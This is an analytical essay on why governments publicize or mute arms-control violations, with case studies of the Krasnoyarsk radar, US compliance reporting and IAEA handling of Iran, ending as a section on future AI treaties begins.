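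This supports Iklé's argument that deterrence depends on the expected response. It also shows that automatic penalties give a government that does not want to impose them a reason to hide the evidence. The Reagan administration played down Pakistan's nuclear programme to avoid sanctions that would have cut off military aid, according to the National Security Archive.

### Publicity without a penalty

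The critics' argument can also be a reason not to publicize a violation. If a government exposes a violation and then does nothing, other states learn that it caught the violator and did not punish it. If it had kept quiet, they might have thought that it hadn't noticed, or that it was punishing the violator in private. A violator that has already received a private complaint learns less from the announcement, because it knows it was caught.

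Germany's rearmament is a clear example. In 1935 Hitler openly renounced the Versailles limits, and the Allies objected but took no action. The violation was public knowledge by then, and the next year he sent troops into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised. North Korea likewise ignored a series of Security Council resolutions against its missile and nuclear programmes. Koch and colleagues conclude that the United States should not set limits it is unwilling to enforce. Roberts shared this concern when he warned of a paper tiger, since in his two cases other governments had already exposed the cheating and failed to end it.

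But governments can seldom impose a serious penalty without publicity. Legislators will not fund new weapons, and allies will not join sanctions, in response to a violation they don't know about. By the critics' reasoning, the temporary silence that Rovner defends makes sense only if the government uses the time to prepare a penalty, because otherwise it gives the violator more time to cheat.

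## The Krasnoyarsk radar: the arguments before President Reagan

By July 1988, the US government had been saying publicly for more than four years that a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, violated the ABM Treaty. President Reagan's advisers agreed on that and on most of the underlying facts. They disagreed about whether to call the radar a material breach, a legal finding that would entitle the United States to suspend or leave the treaty. The violation was already public, so if the government played anything down, it was the legal label and the penalty.

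### Why the radar was illegal

A national missile defence needs large radars, which take longer to build than its other parts. A radar deep inside the country can also calculate where incoming warheads will land and direct interceptors at them. The treaty's negotiators therefore restricted where each side could put such radars, so that preparations for a forbidden defence would be visible years in advance. Article VI(b), which Nitze and Timbie quote in full in *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, required new early-warning radars to stand along the edge of the country and face outward. A separate agreed statement allowed large radars elsewhere for a few purposes, such as tracking objects in space.

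American analysts identified the radar in July 1983. It stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed north-east across Siberia, according to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984). The Soviets said they were building it to track objects in space, but its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, as they did on other Soviet early-warning radars. That angle suits a radar that watches the horizon.

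In August 1983, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* criticized the administration for being "strangely silent". Reagan reported to Congress on 23 January 1984 that the radar was a violation, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. This public finding came about six months after the radar's discovery, a far shorter gap than in the case of the 9M729 missile.

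Some Soviet officials privately accepted the charge. Katayev, a Communist Party defence official, admitted in a reference note (1986) that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inland. In September 1987 the Soviets let American congressmen and journalists visit the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. The next month Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that only dismantling the radar would be enough, according to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010).

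### The meeting of 6 July 1988

The treaty required a review every five years, and the next was due by 2 October 1988. Twenty senators, including Malcolm Wallop, who had criticized Western silence, had written to urge Reagan to declare a material breach at the review. His advisers argued for 43 minutes in the White House Situation Room. Shultz was in Thailand and sent his view after hearing their arguments. The table draws on the minutes published by the U.S. Department of State and on the messages from Shultz and Graham.

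| Adviser | Post | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Carlucci | Defense secretary | Declare a material breach at the review, then choose a response |
| Edwin Meese | Attorney general | Declare it, but promise not to leave the treaty |
| James Baker | Treasury secretary | Declare it after the review |
| William Burns | Head of the arms control agency | Threaten it at the review and declare it if the Soviets refused to act |
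| Edward Rowny | Arms control adviser | Declare it and suspend only part of the treaty |
| William Graham | Science adviser | Declare it and expand missile defence |
| George Shultz | Secretary of state | Keep to the existing policy and look at responses in the autumn |
| John Whitehead | Deputy secretary of state | Wait, because the existing policy was working |
| Max Kampelman | Arms negotiator | Respond if necessary, but without the label |
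| Paul Nitze | Arms control adviser | Avoid the label, which would achieve nothing |
| Robert Herres | Vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Wait at least until the radar was working |

### Law and military importance

Before the meeting, Reagan's national security adviser, Colin Powell, wrote in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* that government lawyers and policy experts all thought the ban on such radars was essential to the treaty. They differed over when breaking the ban became a material breach. Most thought it already had, because each year of construction used up some of the warning time the treaty was meant to provide. Meese compared the Soviets to a burglar who climbs in through a window and out again, and has still committed a crime. Herres thought there could be no material breach until the radar was switched on, since nobody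 would know what it could do before then. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, also thought the radar had to be operational.

The majority had the better legal argument. A rule meant to give years of warning is not much use if a government can object seriously only when the radar is finished. American negotiators made a similar argument that summer about two smaller radars, which the Soviets had moved from a test range to an electronics plant at Gomel. Under their instructions, the move was a violation whether or not the equipment was working. In September Shultz himself told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that Krasnoyarsk was more than a technical violation, because the ban on such radars was the treaty's chief protection against a sudden breakout. His argument for removing the radar came close to an argument that the breach was material.

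The advisers also argued about what the words "material breach" would commit the United States to. Kampelman called them "magic words" that everyone would take to mean that Washington intended to leave the treaty. Rowny answered that the United States could suspend one part and say clearly that it was keeping the rest. The declaration may not have been necessary. The paper Reagan received before the meeting said he would have to declare a material breach before suspending any of the treaty's provisions, but a Pentagon report that Carlucci sent to the White House later that year (*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci*) advised that international law allowed a proportionate response without such a declaration, even if the treaty would otherwise forbid that response.

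Carlucci said that the radar went to the heart of the treaty and was part of a pattern of Soviet radar construction. The senators suspected that the Soviets meant to use it to direct a missile defence. They pointed out that it was near important missile bases and that building it so far inland gave the Soviets at least six minutes less warning. Herres replied that one radar added little militarily, and that the Soviets could break out of the treaty without it. Graham accepted that this radar alone was not the problem, but worried about the network of legal radars it would join.

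William Webster, the head of the CIA, had a more ordinary explanation. He passed around a drawing showing that the radar filled a gap in the Soviet early-warning system. The Soviets should have built it on the edge of the country, but the land there was wasteland, so they had probably put it as close to the edge as they could. He was certain it was not a space-tracking radar. Intelligence agencies disagreed about whether it could also direct a missile defence.

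Other evidence supports Webster. Hoffman reports that a 1986 CIA study had concluded that the Soviets chose the site to save money and to be near transport. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, found that the Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to modernise its warning network. Building a warning radar in the wrong place to save money is less alarming than secretly preparing a national missile defence. But the treaty banned a radar at that site either way, and Webster, who had declined to take sides on policy, said he thought it was a material breach.

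### Moscow, Congress and the allies

Whitehead argued that the existing policy was working. The Soviets had stopped building the radar, which was still three or four years from completion, and had hinted that they might dismantle it as part of START, the treaty then under negotiation to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Carlucci feared that the pressure on Moscow would ease if Reagan did nothing new. He also warned that if Reagan would not declare a material breach in such a clear case, no later president would. Burns wanted to take the threat of such a declaration with him to the review, and thought that dropping it after so much press discussion might look weak.

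Webster agreed that Moscow might take inaction for weakness, but he did not expect a declaration to achieve much soon. He thought the Soviets would wait for the next president and use every delaying procedure in the Vienna Convention. They would accuse the United States of breaking the treaty itself by modernising its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. They would also say Washington wanted an excuse to escape the treaty's limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme.

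At least one adviser, Graham, wrote to Reagan that SDI and the treaty had inconsistent aims and that the United States would have to find a way out of the treaty. He thought American technology would win a race to build defences, but Shultz and the Joint Chiefs thought the Soviets were better placed to exploit the treaty's collapse in the near term. The argument over a legal term therefore reflected a disagreement about whether the treaty was worth keeping.

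James Miller, the budget director, asked how likely a declaration was to make the Soviets take the radar down. The minutes don't record anyone giving him an estimate. Meese took up Miller's other question, about Sofaer's legal opinion, and the discussion went back to whether the matter was legal or political.

Reagan's advisers also disagreed about how Congress would react. The House had voted unanimously in 1987 that the radar was a violation, and the Senate had agreed by a large majority. But Alan Kranowitz, who handled relations with Congress, doubted that most members knew what "material breach" meant. He expected at least a month of hearings if Reagan used the term and protests from the twenty senators if he did not. Meese pointed out that those senators were the ones who supported the defence budget. Kampelman and Nitze thought that many more members would object if Reagan declared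 a material breach, and that the allies would too.

Shultz and Graham both appealed to Reagan's place in history. In a message attached to a second memorandum from Powell, Shultz called a declaration "bad policy and bad politics" and said that it could damage the legacy of Reagan's arms control achievements. Graham wrote that frankness about Soviet violations would be among the administration's proudest legacies. Shultz's message gives some support to the view that leaders play down violations to protect their own policies, but a president could also build a reputation on exposing them.

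### The missing response

Powell told the meeting that the government was "kind of short on programmatic responses", meaning new weapons or defence programmes. Carlucci said that the government should have had a response ready, but that Reagan could make the declaration first and then work out the response with Congress. Opponents of a declaration saw the lack of a response as a serious weakness in the plan, because a charge without a penalty might look weak to Moscow.

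In *Memorandum From William Heiser, William Tobey, and Robert Linhard*, three members of Powell's staff considered what would happen when reporters asked how the United States would respond. Few of the president's advisers wanted to suspend or end the treaty, so officials might end up listing all the things they did not plan to do.

The Pentagon report shows how hard it was to find a good penalty. It listed eleven options, including more Minuteman missiles and a limited missile defence. Carlucci wrote that all of them had drawbacks and that Congress was unlikely to provide new money. The Pentagon had also considered delaying the retirement of two missile submarines, but decided against it because both would run out of fuel during 1989. Carlucci thought that the president had already found "a most fitting political response" by refusing to conclude START while the radar stood. He had been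 the leading advocate of a declaration in July, but by the end of the year he was praising the penalty that Shultz had recommended instead.

### Reagan's decision

Heiser and colleagues advised Reagan not to declare a material breach for the time being. They argued that nothing had changed at the site to explain a stronger charge, and that the government had no response to offer. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs might also have to tell Congress that the Chiefs had not recommended the step. Heiser and colleagues admitted the other side had very good arguments. They were most troubled that so much of their case rested on "our judgment of the political realities we face". They left some of it out of the draft memorandum for the president, and suggested that Powell might prefer to discuss these "sensitive considerations" with him in person.

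This is unusually direct evidence of muting. Most of the advisers privately thought the radar was a material breach, and the staff's reasons for not saying so were largely political. Herres and Sofaer are exceptions, because they seem to have doubted that the radar met the legal test.

Reagan accepted the advice in early August. He first ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Decision Directive 312*, to study possible responses by 1 November. On 15 August he approved the delegation's instructions in *National Security Decision Directive 313*. The Americans were to demand that the Soviets demolish the transmitter and receiver buildings and blow up the foundations. They were to reject any trade for Thule and Fylingdales and say there could be no START treaty while the radar stood. If the Soviets still refused, Washington would "have to consider" declaring a material breach after the review.

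The directive describes the radar as "a significant violation of a central element of the ABM Treaty". This wording is very close to the definition of a material breach, so the Americans could make nearly the same charge without using the term, and could still threaten to use it later.

Some of Powell's staff had warned that a declaration would become harder as time passed, and Meese had said much the same at the meeting. On 18 January 1989, two days before he left office, Reagan wrote in his diary that there was no time left to change "serious breach" to "Material Breach", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on his last weeks.

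### From the failed review to the admission

The review opened in Geneva on 24 August. Over lunch that day Viktor Karpov, the Soviet foreign ministry's head of arms control, told Burns that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong place. He first offered to limit it to tracking objects in space, then said the Soviets might have to destroy it. Three days later he asked the United States not to "rub its nose in it" if the Soviet Union gave way. But on 30 August he said that he had no authority to agree to destroy the radar and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed doing so. Messages to Powell in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the review describe these conversations.

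The review ended the next day without agreement. Reagan had not declared a material breach, but Washington then announced publicly that it might do so and that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until the radar came down, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported.

On the day the review ended, a Soviet negotiator, Yuri Roslyakov, called the radar "a stupid mistake". Over lunch on 8 September, he added that those responsible were dead and that Moscow could not accept a solution that humiliated Gorbachev, who was not to blame. In *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, Ifft (1988) reported these remarks and recommended a face-saving exchange in which the Soviets would promise to dismantle the radar and a joint statement would say something positive about the treaty.

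Shultz and Shevardnadze met later that month. Shevardnadze proposed turning the site into an international space research centre. He also repeated an older offer to dismantle the radar if both sides agreed to stay in the ABM Treaty for a fixed period. Shultz did not object to a research centre, provided that nothing remained that could serve as the banned radar. The two sides came closer but could not agree on how much to destroy. Karpov offered to remove the transmitter antenna, while Burns insisted that the receiver had to be removed too, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of their last discussion.

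Reagan (1988) told Congress in December that the violation remained uncorrected and continued to raise the issue of material breach. The Soviet Union announced in September 1989 that it would dismantle the radar, as The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw* (1989) reported. In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, had been "an open violation" of the treaty. He said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

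Hoffman doubts this excuse because Shevardnadze had signed a paper about the radar in November 1987. That paper is weaker evidence than Hoffman suggests, since it presents the violation only as an American accusation. But Katayev had admitted the violation internally eleven months earlier, so any leader who asked could have learned the truth.

### Why Moscow gave way

Shultz could say events had proved him right, since the radar came down without a declaration of material breach. That shows the declaration was unnecessary, but not that it would have done harm. Restraint seems to have reduced the pressure on Moscow for a while. Ifft spoke to three Soviet officials just after the review collapsed and found none of them at all concerned. Roslyakov even suggested that Moscow might do better to settle with the next administration, which it did. But a declaration could have helped the Kremlin faction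 that wanted to keep the radar, and the Soviets plainly cared about embarrassment.

Reagan's public charge in January 1984 did not by itself stop construction, which continued until October 1987, well after Gorbachev had come to power. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from September 1988 records Shevardnadze complaining to Shultz that the Soviets would have preferred confidential talks, but that an "uproar of accusations" had forced them to answer in public. His complaint suggests that publicity made the radar harder to defend.

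The dispute over the Soviet germ weapons programme is roughly comparable, because Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Karpov dealt with both. In 1989 their government admitted the radar violation, which Washington had denounced in public, but in 1990 it denied the germ weapons violation, which London and Washington had raised in private. Publicity may explain part of the difference. Denial was also much less useful at Krasnoyarsk, because satellites could photograph the radar, whereas the Soviets could disguise biological weapons laboratories as civilian ones.

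The US refusal to sign START gave Moscow a practical reason to act. The United States could impose this penalty without building new weapons or leaving the ABM Treaty. The penalty could also continue after Reagan left office, and the briefing papers for his successor, George H. W. Bush, repeated the condition. The evidence for this explanation is limited because the documents on the Soviet side date from before the final decision, so they cannot show how much START mattered in 1989.

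A Soviet paper of November 1987, which the National Security Archive published as *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, proposed as a last resort to dismantle the radar's equipment if the United States and the Soviet Union both promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. Moscow wanted the treaty to restrain SDI, but the radar was giving Americans a reason to abandon it. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* (1989) suggested that Shevardnadze had admitted the violation partly to remove that reason.

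The Soviet Union also lost fairly little by giving up the radar. Podvig judges that the gap in warning coverage was not a serious risk, because the only American missiles that could exploit it were submarine-launched and poorly suited to a disarming first strike. Gorbachev could blame the radar on his predecessors, as Shevardnadze did with the invasion of Afghanistan in the same speech.

Gorbachev's wish to save the ABM Treaty and the American refusal to sign START probably explain most of the reversal. The public charge seems to have mattered mainly because it made that refusal credible. After Reagan called the radar a violation and both houses of Congress agreed, any president would have found it very hard to ask the Senate to approve START while the radar stood.

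## Do mandatory reports and independent offices prevent silence?

President Reagan made his charge against the Krasnoyarsk radar in January 1984, in the first of the compliance reports that Congress now requires every year. Supporters of this requirement think it discourages silence, because a president who must report by a fixed date has to either disclose a suspicion or risk someone noticing the omission. They also want the report written by an office that does not negotiate treaties, because officials who don't need a new agreement have less reason to overlook breaches of an existing one.

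Sceptics point out that the executive controls the evidence, the report's wording and the office that writes it. It can send the report late, soften it or reorganise the office. Some critics fear the opposite, that a president will use the report to accuse states he already wants to break with, and keep the proof in a secret annex.

### What the law requires

Section 2593a of title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Annual Report to Congress*, requires the president to send six congressional committees a report by 15 April each year on whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control commitments. The report must identify every open question about another country's compliance, in unclassified form as far as practicable. For each significant issue, it must also cover what the United States has done to resolve it, the damage to American security and any steps that might reduce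 that damage.

The secretary of state prepares the report and must consult the defense and energy secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but only the director of national intelligence has to agree to it. The report is unclassified and may have classified annexes. Since 1999 the secretary has had to summarise in detail, at least in the annexes, what the intelligence agencies concluded about possible violations. Legislators with access to the annexes can therefore compare the public wording with those conclusions, which they could not do while Kissinger's staff were holding back reports on SALT.

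Congress has also tried to stop the executive from dropping issues without explanation. Any significant question raised in a report since 1995 must stay in later reports until the executive has resolved it and told Congress how. The law sets no penalty for a late report, but since 2015 it has required the director of national intelligence to send the committees a separate assessment by 15 June if the president misses the April deadline.

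### Who writes the report

The early reports covered only the Soviet Union. By 1985 they listed nine cases of Soviet violations, according to Ford's history of the reports, *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020). A 1994 law widened them to cover other countries and agreements such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ford was the official responsible for the report when he wrote the history, and he used it to argue that Moscow cheats most when relations are bad.

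The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Congress created in 1961, drafted the reports at first. It was separate from the State Department but took part in negotiations. Its director, William Burns, spoke for the United States at the 1988 review of the ABM Treaty.

In 1999 the government abolished the agency and moved its work into the State Department. Until then the agency's director had written the report and only consulted the head of intelligence. The law that abolished the agency made the secretary of state responsible for writing the report and required the head of intelligence to agree to it. This strengthened the check on how the report used evidence, but the report was now written inside the department that manages foreign relations.

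Later that year Congress required the State Department to have an assistant secretary for verification and compliance, whose bureau would be separate from the one that negotiated treaties. For a while the separation was real, and the bureau's head could say things that a treaty's negotiators would have found hard to say. In 2002 George W. Bush's administration signed a treaty with Russia on strategic warheads that contained no verification measures. Paula DeSutter, who ran the new bureau, told a journalist that her staff did not consider the treaty "effectively verifiable", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Names Alleged Treaty Violators*.

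The bureau's name kept changing, and so did its duties.

| Date | Office responsible for the report |
|---|---|
| 1984 to 1999 | Arms Control and Disarmament Agency |
| 2005 | Bureau of Verification and Compliance |
| 2010 | Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation |
| 2020 | Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance |
| April 2025 | Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability |
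| From July 2025 | Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation |

The separation had broken down well before 2025. Rose Gottemoeller headed the verification bureau in 2009 and 2010 while she was also the chief American negotiator of New START. This was a problem even if she was honest, because she was in charge of deciding whether Russia was keeping its existing agreements while trying to reach a new one with it.

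In July 2025 the State Department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. DiNanno (2026) gave the official case for the merger in his testimony to senators, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*. He said the two bureaus had often been "at odds with each other" and were now "integrated, aligned, and complementary". Alignment is a sensible aim for most government work, but in judging compliance, a second office that disagrees is useful because it can object when the first one overlooks something.

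The merged bureau now also arranges nuclear trade with some of the countries whose compliance with nuclear promises it judges. DiNanno's list of its early successes included nuclear cooperation agreements that he expected to be lucrative for American industry, visa refusals, and easier rules for drone exports, but no compliance finding.

Verification continues. DiNanno told the senators that another new bureau had recently inspected China's Zhongshan station in Antarctica, the first such American inspection since 2012. But the loss of specialists may matter more than how the bureaus are organised. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) argues that the government has lost trained staff, routines and professional relationships as well as an agency.

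### Late reports and missing issues

The executive has often missed the April deadline.

| Edition | When it became public |
|---|---|
| 2003 | June |
| 2005 | 30 August |
| 2010 | July |
| 2012 | August |
| 2014 | July |
| 2019 | August |
| 2020 | Summary on 15 April, full report on 23 June |
| 2021 | 15 April |
| 2025 | April |

The 2005 edition covered events only up to the start of 2004, so its newest findings were twenty months old at publication. Officials said they had wanted to make it more thorough and had been busy with Libya's promise to give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. The pandemic reportedly delayed the full 2020 edition (Loftis 2020, *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report*).

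Most of this lateness is probably ordinary bureaucratic delay. The State Department is also slow with reports that have nothing to do with violations. In GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), federal auditors urged it to tell Congress about new international agreements more promptly and fully. Delay still helps an administration that wants to hold bad news until after a vote or a summit, and outsiders cannot easily tell deliberate delay from the ordinary kind.

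Leaving an issue out of a mandatory report is better evidence that a government is playing it down than publishing the report late. According to Ford, officials wrote in every edition of the US compliance report from 2010 to 2013 that there had been "no [INF] issues raised in the intervening period". Yet by the end of 2011 the administration had concluded that Russia's missile tests raised a compliance concern.

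The sentence may have been literally true. Washington did not raise the missile with Moscow until May 2013, and the 2013 edition probably covered the previous calendar year, as the 2025 one did. But the law requires the report to cover every compliance question, whether or not anyone has raised it with the other side. The classified annexes may have said more, and some members of Congress already knew about the tests. At best, then, the report informed a few legislators while giving the public a false impression.

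Something similar seems to have happened with biological weapons. In 2005 the State Department named six countries, including China, that it believed had or were pursuing such weapons. The public section on biological weapons in the 2018 edition covered only Russia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019). The 2019 edition also covered China, Iran and North Korea (State Department, 2019). According to The Washington Times (2020), officials wrote in the 2020 report that they had been concerned about China "for many years". The rule against dropping unresolved issues allows officials to move them into an annex, where the public cannot see that they still exist.

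Critics on the right objected to this vagueness. Spring and Dodge (2012), in *Annual Compliance Report*, called the 2012 edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and complained that it was about a third as long as the 2005 edition. They wanted Congress to demand more analysis and a clearer account of what the government should do.

Congress eventually wrote stricter reporting rules for the INF case. In December 2014 it ordered the president to report within 90 days on whether the Russian violation was a material breach, and to provide briefings every six months. In 2017 it told the director of national intelligence to notify congressional committees within 15 days of determining that Russia had tested, developed or deployed a system inconsistent with the treaty. This was unusual because policy officials normally decide whether conduct breaks a treaty. But the law set no deadline for making the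 determination, so it could not force a reluctant director to make one.

The April 2025 report appears to be the latest public edition. It is unclear whether the State Department sent Congress a 2026 report. If the department missed the deadline, the director of national intelligence owed the committees an assessment by 15 June, and that assessment could also have included a classified annex.

DiNanno accused China of the June 2020 nuclear test in a speech, not in the annual report, about ten weeks before the 2026 report was due. The law may not have required the department to report the charge, because it covers agreements in which the United States participates. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2020 that the department does not assess compliance with the test ban treaty because the Senate never ratified it. Officials have instead discussed testing under the heading of voluntary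 moratoria, which gives them more freedom over what to include.

### Accusations without enough evidence

A duty to report suspicions can also lead a government to keep repeating a wrong one. In the 1984, 1985 and 1988 reports, American officials voiced concern that Soviet underground tests were exceeding the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The two governments then measured each other's tests in joint experiments. Ford, who is no defender of Soviet conduct, writes that these showed "the Soviets had not been cheating". The yellow rain charge also stayed in the reports for years after the government's own investigators failed to confirm it.

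The verification bureau went beyond the intelligence on Cuba in 2005. Policy officials stated in that year's report that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". The intelligence agencies unanimously thought it was unclear whether Cuba had such a programme or had ever had one. Separating the bureau from negotiators had protected it from the temptation to excuse a treaty partner, but it could still overstate the case against an enemy.

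Readers could discount the charge because the report included the agencies' disagreement. This may not prove that the approval rules work, since the dispute over Cuba had become public earlier that year, when the Senate considered John Bolton's nomination as ambassador to the United Nations. Still, printing the dissent was much better than choosing between the two views, because it let officials state a suspicion without pretending that the analysts shared it.

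The 2020 report provoked the most criticism of this kind. The first public version was a summary. The department had expressed only "concerns" about possible secret Chinese nuclear tests, as Loftis pointed out, but some early news reports wrongly suggested that Washington had concluded China was conducting them. The full version gave the public little more information.

The department was also inconsistent about Russia. In 2019 it wrote that Russia had conducted "nuclear weapons tests" with a nuclear yield, but in 2020 it called them "nuclear weapons-related experiments" and admitted that it did not know how many, "if any", had taken place in 2019. Ford presents the second version as building on the first, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* describes it as an apparent retreat. The change from "tests" to "experiments" favours the Association's reading.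 But "if any" applied only to 2019, so the department had not withdrawn its charge about earlier years.

The Federation of American Scientists thought the administration was using the report to justify leaving treaties. One sign was a new three-and-a-half-page section on the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, unilateral American and Russian pledges from 1991 and 1992 that had no verification. A finding that Russia had broken these pledges could suggest that it could not be trusted to keep any agreement.

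Yet in the same report the department found that Russia was complying with New START, which President Trump was reluctant to extend. An administration that wanted the report only to support its policy would have had good reason to omit this finding. Evidence from the treaty's inspections and data exchanges may have made the finding hard to avoid. In this case the duty to report led the department to publish a finding that weakened the case for the president's apparent policy.

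### Pakistan and the cost of an honest answer

Although Pakistan was not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Pressler Amendment of 1985 automatically barred American aid and arms sales to it unless the president certified each year that it did not possess a nuclear explosive device. He also had to certify that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan getting one.

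Pakistan was then the main route by which American weapons reached the rebels fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Reagan, and then George H. W. Bush, signed the certificate every year through 1989.

The law's wording made it easier to certify Pakistan. Some senators had wanted the president to certify also that Pakistan was not developing a bomb, which he could hardly have done honestly. The administration resisted, and Congress settled for requiring him to certify that Pakistan did not possess one. A country that had made the parts of a bomb but not assembled them could arguably pass. In his 1988 letter, Reagan reminded Congress that the law covered only possession, and warned that it might become impossible to judge this with any certainty.

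The certificates may therefore have been literally true, at least in the early years, as the sentence about the INF Treaty may have been. But they were much more reassuring than the intelligence. The government had good evidence that Pakistan was working towards a bomb, and officials had a strong reason not to look too closely at how close it was to having one.

In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and most aid to Pakistan stopped. Part of the reason was probably that Washington needed Pakistan less after Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. But Bush had signed the certificate in October 1989, months after the withdrawal, when Washington was still arming the Afghan rebels. American intelligence believed that Pakistan took further steps towards a finished weapon in 1990, so the evidence had changed as well as Washington's need for Pakistan.

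The earlier arithmetic on standards of proof shows why an automatic penalty matters. Suppose that missing a violation costs a government 1, and so does making a false charge. A finding also triggers a penalty that costs the government c, whether or not the finding is correct. If p is the probability of a violation, silence has an expected cost of p, and a finding has an expected cost of (1 − p) + c. The government should make the finding when

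p > (1 + c)/2

Without the penalty, a government must be more than 50 per cent sure of a violation before it prefers to make a finding. With a penalty of 0.6, it must be more than 80 per cent sure. If the penalty is 1 or more, even a government that is certain of a violation will prefer not to make a finding.

Nicholas Miller's research on sanctions suggests that automatic penalties can still deter a state that has not yet started a nuclear programme. The incentive to play down evidence arises once a state has started one.

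One compromise is to let the president report the violation and then waive the penalty. American law already allowed this for a different part of Pakistan's programme. The Symington Amendment restricted aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without full international inspection, but from 1981 the president could waive the restriction for Pakistan in the national interest, so he did not have to deny what Pakistan was doing. A waiver weakens the threat of a penalty, because a useful ally will expect to get one. But the president has to admit that he is putting another interest first, and Congress can challenge that choice.

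### How the international inspectors report

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates these decisions further. Its statute requires inspectors to report any non-compliance they find to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member governments. The board decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If it has, the board must call on the state to correct it and must also report the matter to the UN Security Council, which decides on any binding penalty.

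The case of Iran shows that this system can stall after the inspectors report. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz. In November 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had hidden enrichment and other nuclear work for many years, in breach of its inspection agreement. That month the board strongly criticised Iran but made no formal finding of non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and a referral to the Security Council might have ended the deal.

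The board made the finding in September 2005, after the talks had broken down and Iran had restarted part of its programme. Twenty-two members voted in favour, one voted against and twelve abstained. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, more than two years after ElBaradei's report.

Member governments played down the violation for much the same reason that Washington and London had kept quiet about Soviet germ weapons. But the inspectors had already set out the facts, so member governments could delay only the label and the referral. Other governments could use those facts in the meantime. In its August 2005 report, the State Department based its charge that Iran wanted nuclear weapons partly on the "documented 18-year record" of Iran's secret nuclear work.

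The board can also be lenient. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, and the board chose not to find the country in non-compliance. The amounts were tiny and South Korea had cooperated, so the decision may have been fair, but it probably helped that South Korea was an American ally with no known weapons programme at the time.

The agency has weaknesses that a national government does not. Its inspectors need the suspected state's permission to enter, and to find hidden sites they often depend on intelligence that governments choose to share and the agency keeps confidential. It also needs money from its members. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes reported American limits on funding for two leading international agencies whose work, according to the State Department,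 serves American security. A large contributor that dislikes a finding can make later inspections harder to fund, even if it cannot change the finding.

### What seems to make a difference

The most valuable protection is probably to separate the finding of a violation from the decision on a penalty. The Pressler Amendment is an example of what can happen when one signature decides both. In the Iranian case, facts came out even while governments were still arguing about what to do. Because a finding without a penalty can encourage a violator, governments need to decide on the penalty soon after the finding and publicly explain any decision to do nothing.

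Access to raw intelligence matters more than formal independence. An independent office that sees only what policy officials pass on can be as badly informed as the American SALT negotiators were in the summer of 1973. It also needs staff whose careers do not depend on what they find. DeSutter's remark about the 2002 treaty suggests that a separate bureau can speak more freely, but the bureau's finding on Cuba suggests that it can also be too eager to find violations. Published dissent is the best correction for both understatement and overstatement, because it shows readers how strong the evidence is without revealing the source.

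Deadlines help least on their own. Officials can meet one with a vague sentence, or miss it with few consequences unless Congress is prepared to use its power over budgets and appointments. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) lists this power among Congress's roles in arms control. A deadline that runs from a formal determination is especially weak. It would be stronger if it ran from the day analysts first reported a serious suspicion, even if officials could say only that they were unsure.

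American law would need only a small change to work better. The director of national intelligence has to write a separate assessment only when the president's report is late, so a president can avoid it by sending a thin report on time. If Congress required both reports every year, legislators could compare them. The president appoints the director, who might soften the second report to match the first, but the analysts who supplied the evidence could then object to both.

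## Why AI violations might be easier to overlook

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how much computation a country may use to train an AI model, so no government has had to decide what to say about a breach. Claims about how governments would react are inferences from older treaties and from research on how an AI agreement might work.

### What governments have agreed so far

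The nearest thing to an AI treaty is a European convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), it is the first legally binding treaty on AI and has 21 signatories, including the United States and Japan. China has not signed. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only one, by the European Union.

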